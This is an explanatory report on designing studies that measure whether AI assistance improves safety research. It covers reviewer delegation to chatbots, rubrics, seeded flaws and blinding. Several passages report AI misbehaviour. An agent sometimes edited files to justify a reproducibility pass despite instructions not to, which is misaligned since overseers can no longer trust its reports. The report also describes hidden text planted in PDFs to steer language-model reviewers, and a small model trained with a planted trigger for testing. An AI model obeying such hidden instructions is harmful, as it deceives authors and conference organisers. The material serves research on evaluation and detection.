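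Once the study starts, reviewers should not see one another's scores. When Shah analysed how reviewers changed their scores, he could use only 90 of the 405 reviews by committee members, because earlier reviews of the same paper might have influenced the rest.

### Reviewers who delegate to a language model

A reviewer may also have a chatbot write the review. The study would then measure a language model's judgments, which can differ from experts', as GPT-4.1's did on the student proposals. Semafor reports an estimate that AI probably generated 21% of the reviews at one AI conference in 2025.

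The best evidence on whether a ban on language models works comes from ICML 2026, whose organisers describe their approach in the blog post *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). The conference had two policies. One banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine. Authors could insist on the ban for their own papers, but they then had to be willing to follow it when reviewing, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*.

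The organisers hid text in the PDF of every submission, invisible to a human reader, instructing language models to include two phrases in their review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so any given pair had a less than one in ten billion chance of being picked. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person then checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

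ICML's organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model but had used one, in 795 reviews between them. They removed 51 of these people from the reviewer pool for using one in more than half of their reviews. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each submission, and it rejected the submission if that reviewer broke the rule. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by 398 reviewers.

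The 795 reviews were about 1% of the conference's total, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of language models, so the rate among those under the ban must have been higher. The test also caught only careless users, who gave the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the form. The trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and anyone who reworded the model's text could have avoided detection. The true number of violations could therefore be much larger.

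Study reviewers have better incentives than conference reviewers, who are unpaid and often overloaded. Even so, a study should not rely on a promise. It should require:

- a signed agreement not to give outputs to any AI system, which also protects the authors' anonymity
- for every low score, the number of the premise or the line of code at fault
- a ten-minute call about one randomly chosen review, in which the reviewer explains her scores

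Organisers can add hidden phrases to the files, and should tell reviewers in general terms that the files contain checks. But hidden phrases can't detect a reviewer who asks a chatbot for the scores and writes the comments herself, so the call matters more. The organisers should decide how to handle flagged reviews before any reviews arrive. The simplest rule is to discard and replace them, and to report how many were flagged in each arm.

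Other venues are more permissive. ICLR allows reviewers to use language models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. The Alignment Journal plans to allow them freely, partly because a ban is hard to enforce. It may also give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, but only after they have posted their own, so that the AI report does not influence their reviews. A study could similarly wait until a reviewer has submitted her scores, then show her an AI-written list of objections to the output and let her score it again. The study would still report the first scores as its result. Comparing them with the second would show how often experts change their minds about an output after seeing a flaw they had missed.

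## Writing the scoring rubric

A reviewer who cares most about originality may give a writeup an 8 while another who cares most about rigour gives it a 4, and nobody can tell from the numbers what they disagreed about. A rubric reduces this problem by listing the criteria that every reviewer scores. It also has anchors, which are written descriptions of what particular scores mean.

### Criteria, overall scores and pairwise choices

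Reviewers can score an output on separate criteria, give it one overall score, or choose the better of two outputs. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* used both separate criteria and an overall score. Each scale had written definitions, and reviewers gave a reason for every score. The table shows the correlation between the overall score and each criterion, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

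| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.85 |
| Novelty | 0.73 |
| Expected effectiveness | 0.64 |
| Feasibility | 0.10 |

An idea's feasibility score barely predicted its overall score. This is not because reviewers gave every idea the same feasibility score, since those scores varied about as much as the others. But the organisers had chosen a kind of research that needs little computing power, so reviewers may reasonably have thought most ideas were feasible enough. The correlations also don't prove that excitement drove the overall scores, because reviewers may form one general impression and then score every criterion to match it.

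A reviewer of safety research might similarly reward a bold claim about advanced AI and overlook a gap in the argument for it. Separate criteria make this easier to detect. If the assisted arm leads by 0.8 points overall but its arguments score no higher for support, AI may have made the outputs more appealing without making their claims better supported. Separate scores also help explain a difference. When Si and colleagues had reviewers score finished projects, AI and human ideas tied on code quality, but AI ideas scored lower on soundness (4.73 versus 5.38). The soundness difference was significant only when each review counted as a separate data point.

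An average of the criteria can't replace the overall score, because an original topic could then make up for an argument that fails. One solution is to let reviewers choose the overall score freely and then apply a cap in the analysis. For example, a conceptual writeup that scores 3 or less for support could count as at most a 4 overall. The organisers should set the cap before they see any scores, and report the results with and without it.

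Pairwise choices avoid the problem of some reviewers scoring more harshly than others. One reviewer might give two writeups 8 and 7 while another gives them 5 and 4, but both prefer the first. The method works best when both writeups answer the same question and reviewers find it easier to rank them than to score them.

A reviewer's choice between two outputs doesn't show how much better one is than the other. Suppose the assisted output is better by 0.5 points in three of four pairs and worse by 3.5 points in the fourth. Assisted outputs then win 75% of the comparisons but are worse by 0.5 points on average. A choice also doesn't show whether both outputs are bad, and reading them side by side may draw attention to differences in style.

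The Stanford study compared direct scoring with pairwise comparison only for language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper from a pair of ICLR submissions 71% of the time, although models were poor at predicting review scores directly. On the study's own ideas, pairwise comparison raised Claude's agreement with the experts from 51.7% to 53.3% but lowered GPT-4o's from 50% to 45%. Guessing would give 50%. This is weak evidence for either method, and experts may behave differently from models.

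For a study of assistance, scores on a scale are the better main outcome because they let researchers estimate how much AI helps. Adding a pairwise comparison takes little extra work, since in the assignment described earlier each reviewer already reads one assisted and one unassisted answer to each question. After submitting both sets of scores, she can also say which answer she would rather a colleague relied on. These choices need a separate statistical analysis.

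### A rubric for conceptual writeups

Cooper and colleagues developed a rubric for short critiques of conceptual arguments, including arguments about AI safety. Its main criteria are centrality (how important the attacked point is to the argument) and strength (how well the attack succeeds). Raters also score correctness, clarity, and "dead weight", the share of the text that does not contribute to the criticism.

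One of their examples shows how criteria can overlap. The argument under attack praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because voters can express their preferences without strategic voting. The critique describes a voter who likes two candidates almost equally and hates a third. She still has to think strategically about whether to vote for her second choice. Four experts rated this critique from 0 to 1:

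| Expert | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Fourth | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The strength ratings range from 0.55 to 0.94, but the overall ratings differ by only 0.08. The second expert seems to have seen a very successful attack on a minor point, and the third a moderately successful attack on a more important one. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise against using either centrality or strength alone, and multiply the two.

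The draft rubric below is for whole writeups, such as the one on whether trained honesty extends to answers that people cannot check. Reviewers score each criterion from 1 to 10. They can use the numbers between the anchors, and can go below 2 or above 8 if a writeup is worse or better than the anchors describe.

| Criterion | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: is the main claim precise? | Careful readers could take it to mean different things | The claim is definite, but a key term or its scope is vague | Readers can tell which cases it covers and what would make it false |
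| Support: do the premises support it? | It does not follow from the premises, or a necessary premise is clearly false | It follows only with a plausible premise that the author neither states nor defends | It follows from the stated premises, and the author defends the doubtful ones |
| Objection: does the author meet the strongest objection? | The author ignores it or answers a weaker one | The author states it fairly, but the reply only partly works | The reply defeats it, or the author narrows the claim to avoid it |
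| Novelty: is it new after a 20-minute search? | An earlier source gives the same argument for the same claim | The argument is known, but one important step or application is new | The search finds no earlier version of the main argument |
| Usefulness: if it is right, would it change what a researcher does? | The reviewer can't name a decision it would affect | It would change a detail of a project | It would change which project or method a researcher chooses |

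Support and objection overlap in the same way as centrality and strength. If an argument has a gap, one reviewer may give it a lower score for support while another treats the gap as an unanswered objection. Organisers should also report the average of these two criteria and not give much weight to a difference between them.

Scoring novelty requires a search because reviewers may not know where an argument comes from, as Gupta and Pruthi showed when they found copies among AI-generated proposals. The reviewer should search before reading the author's list of earlier arguments, which might steer her away from a closer match, and record the closest source she finds. She should compare the claim and the argument with that source separately. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compares research ideas with earlier papers one aspect at a time, such as the method or the evaluation,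 because an idea can be new in one respect and old in another.

*ScholarEval* also scores an idea's soundness separately from its contribution, and its dataset labels each criticism as major or minor. In one brain-imaging proposal, the lack of a baseline condition is a major criticism, while an unclear rule for selecting data points is a minor one. Safety reviewers could use the same labels, so that ten minor criticisms do not outweigh one that invalidates the argument.

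The rubric scores usefulness instead of excitement. Reviewers assume the claim is right when they score its usefulness, because they have already judged the argument under "support", and they must name the decision that would change. Their answer should be one that another expert can dispute, such as "Labs would stop paying for this kind of monitoring", rather than "very thought-provoking".

### A rubric for interpretability findings

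The second rubric uses the same scale. "Component" here means any part or internal representation of the model that the finding is about.

| Criterion | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention: does the author test the claim by changing the model? | The evidence is only that the component is active when the behaviour occurs | Changing the component changes the behaviour, but other effects of the change could explain this | Several interventions give the results the author predicted in advance |
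| Controls: are there baselines and controls? | There is nothing to compare the effect with | The author compares it with the unaltered model only | The effect is clearly larger than that of changing similar components chosen at random |
| Rivals: does the author exclude rival explanations? | The author considers none | The author tests one, but another obvious one remains | The author tests the most plausible ones and states what the conclusion still assumes |
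| New inputs: does the finding hold on them? | The author tests it only on the prompts used to find it | It holds on new prompts of the same kind | It holds on varied new prompts, and the author reports where it fails |
| Code: does it produce the figures? | A main experiment is missing, or the code contradicts the report | The code runs after small repairs, or gives slightly different numbers | The code reproduces the main figure and does what the report describes |

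The criterion on intervention comes first because most interpretability findings are claims about cause and effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that saying a component computes a function or controls a capability is a causal claim. It suggests asking what the variables are, which interventions define the causal relationships, and what other explanations fit the evidence. For example, a component that is active whenever a model answers in French might determine the language or merely respond to it.

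Interventions can mislead too. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) discuss experiments by Makelov and colleagues with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity recorded on another input. Changing the activity along a direction that seemed to represent a known feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did changing it along a perpendicular direction. The effect therefore did not show that the first direction was the one responsible.

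Lin and Liu argue that authors should state the assumptions under which their evidence supports a causal claim and test at least one of them. None of the ten papers they picked from different areas of interpretability had a section on these assumptions or fully tested whether its claim could be false. The sample was small and not random, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it suggests that many good researchers won't state their assumptions unless the organisers ask them to, so participants should see the rubric before they start.

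*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) shows the need for random controls. It checked 30 interpretability outputs, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. One agent claimed to have found the components a model uses to handle unanswerable questions, but disabling them had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling randomly chosen components.

Random components are not always the right comparison. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that even a well-chosen measure can give good results for reasons unrelated to the variable a researcher is studying. Suppose she copies internal activity from a French prompt into an English one and the model switches to French. She should also try copying activity from a German prompt. If the model still switches to French, the language of the source prompt did not cause the switch, and the copying may only have disturbed the model.

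Ruling out rival explanations is difficult because several mechanisms may produce a behaviour together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an analysis can identify one real causal pathway and miss the rest, which makes it hard to tell whether that pathway is sufficient. An author who has tested only part of the model can still score 8 if she limits her claim to that part and the evidence supports it.

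The criterion on new inputs guards against findings that hold only sometimes, like the "previous-token head". A finding can also depend on the researcher's tools. Lin and Liu cite work on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. In that work, about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Authors who rely on such a tool should therefore check whether their result holds when they change the tool's settings.

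Over 90% of the outputs in Bai and colleagues' study had at least one reproducibility failure, often because the code did not run. Some problems affected the results. One report gave a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun gave 0.72 because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. One human-written project had no code for tests described in its paper. In a benchmark of AI research agents cited by Zhang and colleagues, 16% of judgements involved a requirement that looked satisfied in the paper, but the code or other files contradicted this.

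Reviewers can't be expected to find all this on a first reading. The human experts in Bai and colleagues' study took an average of 2.2 hours per output, which included time to rerun the code and test whether the findings held more widely. It makes more sense for one technician to run the code for every output and give all reviewers the same log. An AI agent could help, since the one in the study found 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found, along with 51 others. But in early runs it sometimes edited the files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. The experts also co-wrote the study, and only one of them checked each output. A person should therefore confirm whatever an agent reports.

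The agent and the experts answered yes-or-no questions, which Bai and colleagues found brittle when the evidence was mixed. This is a reason to prefer graded scores, although structured questions can help reviewers notice what is missing. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, people who had never reviewed a clinical trial used an online checklist tool after a short training module. They correctly classified 6.39 of nine aspects of a paper's reporting, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review.

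The rubric's wording has to settle borderline cases, whether reviewers use anchors or a checklist. Two people who coded 30 interpretability papers for Lin and Liu disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counted as disclosing an assumption. Their agreement on that item was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They worked from titles and abstracts, which may have made the task harder. Having reviewers score the pilot outputs before the study is a good way to find such ambiguities.

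### Keeping polished prose from earning points

Well-written text can hide poor content. Zhang and colleagues describe a test in which language models wrote passages citing earlier papers. Human raters found the passages readable, but on average rated every model below 3 out of 5 for consistency. In another test, one system's literature surveys scored 4.42 out of 5 for content and a rival's scored 4.20. But when a model had to answer questions on the topic using only the surveys, the first system's surveys scored 1.97 out of 10 and the rival's scored 3.19.

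Reviewers should therefore give clarity its own score, which does not count towards the others. Otherwise, they may reward a paper for being pleasant to read by scoring it higher on support or usefulness. They should still mark clarity down when they can't follow the argument. Cooper and colleagues include clarity partly because an argument can be so tangled that nobody can find the mistake. In one of their scoring formulas, if the expert rates a critique's clarity very low, only the clarity and overall ratings count. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the threshold as 0.5 out of 1. A safety study could set a similar threshold and send any output below it to another reviewer before using its other scores.

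Before giving any scores, the reviewer should also:

- restate the main claim in one or two sentences of her own
- name the weakest step, by premise number for a conceptual writeup or by experiment for an interpretability report
- say what would have to be true for that step to hold

The organisers can compare these restatements. If three reviewers give three different versions of the claim, the claim was not precise, however smoothly it read. Having to name the weakest step makes a reviewer look for flaws even in outputs she likes, where she might not otherwise look.

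Reviewers should give a reason for each score that points to something specific in the output. "Premise 3 is doubtful, and the second paragraph defends it with two examples" is an adequate reason for an 8 on support, while "the argument is rigorous" is too general. Requiring reasons won't by itself make reviewers agree, since reviewers in the Stanford ideation study had to give reasons and still agreed little. But the reasons let the organisers check whether a high score rests on the argument or on its presentation.

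### One output scored

The following invented writeup is far shorter than a real one, but has the same parts.

*Claim:* If a developer trains a model to answer honestly wherever people can check its answers, it will also answer honestly where they cannot.

1. The training succeeds, so the model answers honestly whenever people can check.
2. The model cannot tell which answers people can check.
3. A model that cannot tell two kinds of question apart follows the same rule for both.

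*Objection:* The model might learn to say what people believe instead of what is true.

When people can check the answers, their beliefs about them are true, so training doesn't reward the model for reporting what people believe over what is true.

The reviewer restates the claim correctly and identifies the move from premise 3 to the conclusion as the weakest step. The model may follow one rule everywhere, but that rule could be "say what people will believe", which produces honest answers where people can check and false ones where people are mistaken. The author's reply weakens the argument further, because if both rules earn the same reward, training doesn't favor telling the truth either.

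| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 7 | The claim covers a definite set of answers, but "honestly" has no definition |
| Support | 2 | All three premises could be true and the conclusion false; premise 2 is also doubtful, since a question about the year 2100 is plainly uncheckable today |
| Objection | 3 | The author picks the right objection, but the reply fails |
| Novelty | 3 | The search finds a forum post with nearly the same argument |
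| Usefulness | 8 | If the claim were right, developers could stop working on ways to check hard answers |
| Clarity (separate) | 9 | Every step is easy to follow |
| Overall | 3 | The question matters, but the argument gives no reason to accept the answer |

The scores on the five main criteria average 4.6, which is too generous for an argument that fails. A hurried reviewer might have given a higher overall score because the topic is important and the writing is clear. If she had given it a 7, her support score of 2 would have capped it at 4.

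### Seeded flaws

A good rubric is of little use if reviewers overlook the flaws it covers. Organisers can test whether reviewers catch them by mixing in control outputs with flaws planted on purpose. The controls should be separate documents, such as altered pilot writeups, because a flaw planted in a participant's work would lower that person's score.

Studies of journal reviewers give little reason for confidence that reviewers will find a paper's errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* received three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, and that they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. Training had only small effects. According to *Improving transparency and scientific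 rigor in academic publishing*, in several such studies no reviewer found every error, and some found none.

If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of finding a given flaw and missed flaws independently, at least one would find it 66% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. But expert safety reviewers with a rubric and more time may do better than the *BMJ* reviewers did, so a study has to measure how often its own panel finds flaws.

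A report's conclusion can also affect what reviewers notice. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers each assessed one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where it made no difference, and gave the positive version higher scores for its methods. Reviewers may show the same bias against an interpretability report that finds no effect. If AI makes people more or less likely to report null results, that bias would distort the comparison between the arms.

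Planted flaws need to be hard enough to find to be informative. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too easy to show which systems were better, so he began deleting important text as well as inserting mistakes. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Litvak did not test human reviewers or count false alarms.

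Detection rates also depend on the type of error and the reviewer. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of several AI reviewers found 27% of the errors planted in the findings, results or conclusions of 115 papers. Some planted errors take little expertise to spot. One type used in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) is a number in the abstract that contradicts a table.

Flaws in safety outputs should instead undermine the main claim. *FLAWS* (2025) does this for AI papers by having a language model extract a central claim and then edit the paper to invalidate it. Zhang and colleagues report that people confirmed 57 of 58 sampled errors from this benchmark, a check that any study with planted flaws should make. The manuscripts in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* contain errors that deliberately break published reporting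 guidelines. An organiser can similarly break one criterion of the rubric at a time:

- delete a premise that the conclusion needs
- let "honest" change from "says what it believes" to "says what is true" halfway through
- remove the comparison with random components
- make the code test the explanation on the prompts used to find it

One flaw per control output is enough. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted four errors in each copy of a paper and found no clear sign that a blatant error drew attention away from a subtler one. But it tested AI reviewers, and it had no single-error copies for comparison.

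Each reviewer should get at least one flawed control and one that other experts consider sound, because otherwise a reviewer who finds fault with everything would look perceptive. The organisers should count a flaw as found only if the reviewer describes it, since a low score might have another cause. They should also read the reviewer's other criticisms carefully, because these may identify flaws the organisers didn't know about. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark of real errors that authors had acknowledged, in which experts later found a mistake that was not on the list.

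Control outputs can also show whether polished prose makes flaws in an argument harder to find. The organisers write the same flawed argument in plain and in polished prose, and randomly assign each reviewer one version. If 60% find the flaw in the plain version and 35% in the polished one, any higher score for assisted outputs may be partly due to reviewers missing flaws. This test needs many reviewers, because with ten per version a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

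### Models with a planted behaviour

For interpretability, organisers can also plant a behaviour in the model itself. For example, they could train a small model to answer in French whenever a prompt mentions a river, then write two reports. One correctly identifies the trigger. The other claims that the trigger is French cities and supports this with prompts about Paris and Lyon that all mention the Seine or the Rhône. A reviewer who applies the criterion on rival explanations should notice that the second report never tests a prompt that mentions a French city but no river.

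The organisers chose the trigger, but they don't necessarily know which parts of the model detect it, since training can change many parts at once. They can reduce the uncertainty by training only one layer, although the rest of the model still helps produce the answer. If they need to know the whole mechanism, they can use the artificial models described earlier, which researchers compile from known programs, but an explanation that is easy to judge in a compiled model may be much harder to judge in a trained one.

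Participants can also study such a model. If both arms spend half a day looking for the trigger, the organisers will know which findings are right and can check whether reviewers scored those higher than the wrong ones. They can then compare the scores that wrong findings received in each arm. If these are higher in the assisted arm, AI may be making mistakes more convincing, and the organisers should be cautious about any lead that arm has on the main task.

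## Hiding the source of each output

A reviewer may guess that an output is AI-assisted from the file, the prose or the argument. Organisers can clean up the file without affecting the research. Editing the prose is riskier because it can change what the author claims. The argument has to stay as it is because reviewers are judging it.

### Layers of cues

| Layer | What can give the source away | What removes it |
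|---|---|---|
| Metadata and file history | Author's name, editing time, or a code history with forty changes in ten minutes | Copying the text into a new file, and supplying code without its history |
| Template and formatting | Bold labels and nested bullet points | A shared template, laid out by the organisers |
| Length | One arm writes more than the other | A word range for each part of the template |
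| Sentence style | Stock phrases, or slang and typing errors | Rewriting every output in one style |
| Citation habits | Few sources, or many links to the author's own posts | One reference format, a fixed number of sources, and no "as I argued in" |
| Code comments and figures | A comment on every line, or one tool's default colours | Deleting comments, formatting code automatically, and redrawing figures with one script |
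| Content | Objections that a model usually raises, or knowledge that only an insider has | Nothing that leaves the research intact |

Reviewers use several kinds of cues at once to guess an output's source. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, four reviewers explained their guesses about one-page research plans. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", cited nothing or listed irrelevant tools. They took the word "we", citations by author and year, and odd jargon such as "blobs" as signs of a human. They often disagreed about what a feature meant, and one reviewer guessed AI partly because they had "already selected two humans".

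A template can create cues about an output's source as well as remove them. The physics template allowed up to five steps, each with a completion time, and reviewers cited tight five-step plans and round timelines as signs of AI. The models probably filled in the template more uniformly than people did. Organisers can check for such patterns by having a few people and a model complete the template before the study.

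Some signs of AI use, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, are also flaws in the work, so reviewers should see them. If AI helps researchers find better objections, then good objections are also a sign of AI use, and removing them would remove the benefit that the study is trying to measure.

### Style normalisation

Style normalisation means rewriting every output into one common style. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* used this method on top of its shared template. A language model did the rewriting, with instructions that it could change wording and layout but not add, remove or change any detail. Chenglei Si, the first author, checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, expert judges then distinguished AI ideas from human ones with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

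Two of the instructions did change content. The model deleted numbered citations, though it kept those with authors' names, and it changed every mention of a Claude or Llama version to the latest one. Changing the version did little harm to plans for future experiments, but it would make an interpretability report false, because the results apply only to the model tested.

Si was also not an ideal checker, having hand-picked the proposals for one of the AI arms and, according to the paper, expected AI to do better than people. The paper describes a check of the human proposals only, so an error introduced into an AI proposal could have gone unnoticed.

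The AI ideas were also still longer after normalisation, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ideas. If the lengths in each arm roughly followed a bell curve with the published spread, a judge could be right 72% of the time by labelling every idea above about 1,040 words as AI-generated and the rest as human. The 50% result suggests that the judges did not do this, but reviewers who read several ideas might notice the pattern. Longer proposals may also score higher because they have room for more detail.

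A safety study could improve on this procedure as follows:

1. Before work starts, every researcher receives the same template with a word range, such as 1,700 to 2,000 words. Authors do their own cutting, since a model that shortens a text decides what to leave out.
2. Someone who will not review any outputs lists each claim in the original, with its evidence and how certain the author is.
3. One model rewrites the outputs of both arms once, with identical instructions. It should not be the model that the assisted arm used, which might leave more of that arm's prose unchanged.
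4. A program checks that every number, name and quotation has survived.
5. The person who made the list marks each claim as kept, added, lost, softened or strengthened, and restores the original meaning where it changed. The organisers report how many corrections each arm needed.

The wording of the instructions in the third step matters a lot. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. The models added almost no unsupported qualifications when told only to polish the text, but recent GPT models added many when told to produce a paragraph that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra also retracted at least one of the authors' claims in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results.

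Asking for scientific accuracy had nearly the same effect as mentioning review. Organisers should therefore ask the model to polish the text without mentioning reviewers or checking claims. Even with polishing instructions, models softened 3% to 11% of the authors' claims, so somebody still has to compare the original and polished versions.

### Whether rewriting hides AI text from experts

Experienced readers can recognize AI-generated text even after it has been paraphrased. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to sort short magazine and news articles into human-written and AI-generated ones. Five of the participants often used language models for writing. Their majority vote was right on all 60 articles in a set where the AI articles had been paraphrased, and on all 60 in a set where the model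 had been told to sound human.

Individuals were less reliable, and one of the five missed every AI article in the second of those sets. Four other participants, who rarely or never used language models for writing, did about as well as chance on ordinary AI articles. Many safety researchers use language models daily, so they may resemble the experienced group. However, the study did not include research papers, and its models date from 2024.

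The five readers succeeded by comparing rewritten AI text with untouched human text. In a normalised study, the human text has gone through a model too, so an experienced reader may notice AI phrasing in every output and still be unable to tell which arm each one came from. The Stanford test is closer to this because the organisers had normalised both kinds of idea, but it was small and the proposals were short.

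Studies of automatic detectors have the same limitation. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested Jev, a general-purpose model, on text from US federal agencies. Jev would rank a random AI rewrite as more likely to be AI text than a random human original about 86% of the time. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small model made ChatGPT's text easier to detect, because the small model added patterns of its own. After normalisation, such detectors might flag both the assisted and unassisted arms.

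Organisers should tell reviewers that a language model edited every output, so that they don't treat AI-sounding sentences as evidence of which arm produced it. Other cues may remain. Russell and colleagues found that readers also noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions, which a model allowed to change only the wording will leave in place.

### What rewriting does to the argument

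Facts are the easiest part of a text to protect in rewriting. Wang and colleagues examined 11 commercial "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. Each tool changed or dropped a number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained one. An open model instructed to preserve every fact did much better on numbers and names, losing at most 2.8% and 1.1% of them respectively, but it reworded at least two-thirds of the quotations. Its results are a better guide to normalisation, since its instructions resemble those an organiser would write.

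Changes in certainty are more common and harder to detect. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models, mostly small ones, paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed the original's degree of certainty. Across the study's scientific and medical tasks, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

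The average rate for the scientific paraphrases fell from 51% to 40% with instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty. Increases and decreases became about equally common, but many individual sentences were still wrong. A language model made these judgements. Its judgements were closer to the average human judgement than a typical annotator's were, but the annotators agreed only weakly with each other, so the exact rates are uncertain.

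Automatic similarity scores are a poor safeguard because they can miss changes in how confident a text sounds. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in different styles without changing their scientific content. In the cautious versions, hedges such as "may" and "possibly" rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words, yet these versions still scored 0.998 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The AI reviewers in the study preferred confident versions to cautious ones. The study did not test human reviewers.

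Normalisation may also affect the two arms differently. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase scientific findings repeatedly, most of the change in certainty came in the first round. Assisted text has already been through a model, so it may lose few further hedges in normalisation, while unassisted text could lose more. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words became 22.8% less frequent in machine learning abstracts after language models came into use. This fits with assisted prose already having fewer hedges, but other changes in the field could also explain the decline.

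A rewrite can also do harm by improving the work. Two PhD students compared some of GPT-6 Astra's retractions with the full papers for Liao and colleagues, and found that most of the retractions corrected an overstated claim or explanation. Such corrections help an author, but in a blinded study they lead reviewers to credit her with caution she didn't show. Unassisted writers probably have more unclear sentences for a model to repair, so normalisation could make AI assistance look less useful than it is.

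Vague passages need particular care, because a fluent rewrite can make an unfinished thought look complete. However, the instruction to add no details left a gap visible in one of the normalised Stanford proposals, an AI idea with a step called "Constellation Formation". A reviewer complained about the idea and asked, "how do we do the weighted sum?"

Reviewers can't judge an author's clarity from a normalised text, because the model wrote the sentences. If organisers want to know whether AI improves clarity, they need separate readers to score the original texts. They should keep those scores out of the blinded comparison of research quality.

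### One paragraph rewritten twice

The following invented paragraph comes from an unassisted writeup on trained honesty:

> I'm least sure of this step. Honesty might carry over to questions nobody can check, if the model processes them the same way internally. I can't show that it does, because I have only the three toy cases above.

A harmless rewrite changes only the tone:

The next step is the least certain. Honesty might carry over to questions nobody can check, provided the model handles them the same way internally. The three toy cases above are the only evidence, and they do not show that it does.

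The informal phrases are gone, but the doubt, the condition and the limited evidence remain. "In the same way internally" is as vague as "the same way inside", so a reviewer can still ask what it means.

A harmful rewrite reads better:

The model uses the same internal representation of truth for questions people can check and questions nobody can check, so its honesty carries over from the first kind to the second. The three toy cases above support this conclusion.

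This version drops "might" and turns the author's condition into a fact. It also replaces her vague phrase with a specific claim about the model's internals that she never made. Reviewers would therefore be judging the rewriting model's argument instead of hers. A hurried reviewer might raise her score for precision, while a careful one might lower her score for support because three toy cases can't establish such a strong claim.

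A program that checks for missing numbers and names would accept the harmful version, since "three" is still there. The person with the list of claims would catch the problem, because the list describes this claim as conditional and the author as unsure.

### Lighter edits and other alternatives

The physics study edited the proposals more lightly. GPT-4o corrected spelling and grammar in the human proposals with minimal changes to the content, while the AI proposals stayed as the models had written them. All the proposals then received the same visual format. This method is quick and keeps most of the author's wording, but it also leaves many cues to the source, and the reviewers recognised most of the AI proposals. The Stanford judges, who saw fully rewritten ideas, were worse at recognising the AI ones, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the rewriting alone.

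Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that language models significantly altered the meaning of human essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. A light edit therefore needs the same claim-by-claim check, although the checker should have fewer changes to examine.

Human editors can ask what a sentence means before changing it, but their work takes a lot of time. If an editor needs three hours for a 2,000-word writeup, 40 writeups will take 120 hours, not counting the time to check the edits. The editor also has to understand the subject well enough to preserve technical distinctions, and someone with that knowledge might be more useful as a reviewer. If several editors share the work, each should edit an equal number of outputs from each arm, without knowing which arm any output came from.

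The organisers could remove more of the author's prose by reducing each output to a one-page structured summary of its claim, premises, evidence, strongest objection and reply. Reviewers would finish sooner, but they would depend on the summariser's understanding. The summariser might repair an argument by supplying a missing link between two premises, or damage it by overlooking a qualification. Authors could write their own summaries without AI, but their personal styles would return.

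Organisers could go further and show reviewers only numbered claims with the evidence for each. This suits interpretability findings, where the evidence might be the prediction the author filed in advance, the results of the intervention and controls, and a log of the code running. It suits conceptual work less well because reviewers mainly have to judge the reasoning that connects the claims. This format would also hide poor explanations, which matter if other researchers are supposed to use the work.

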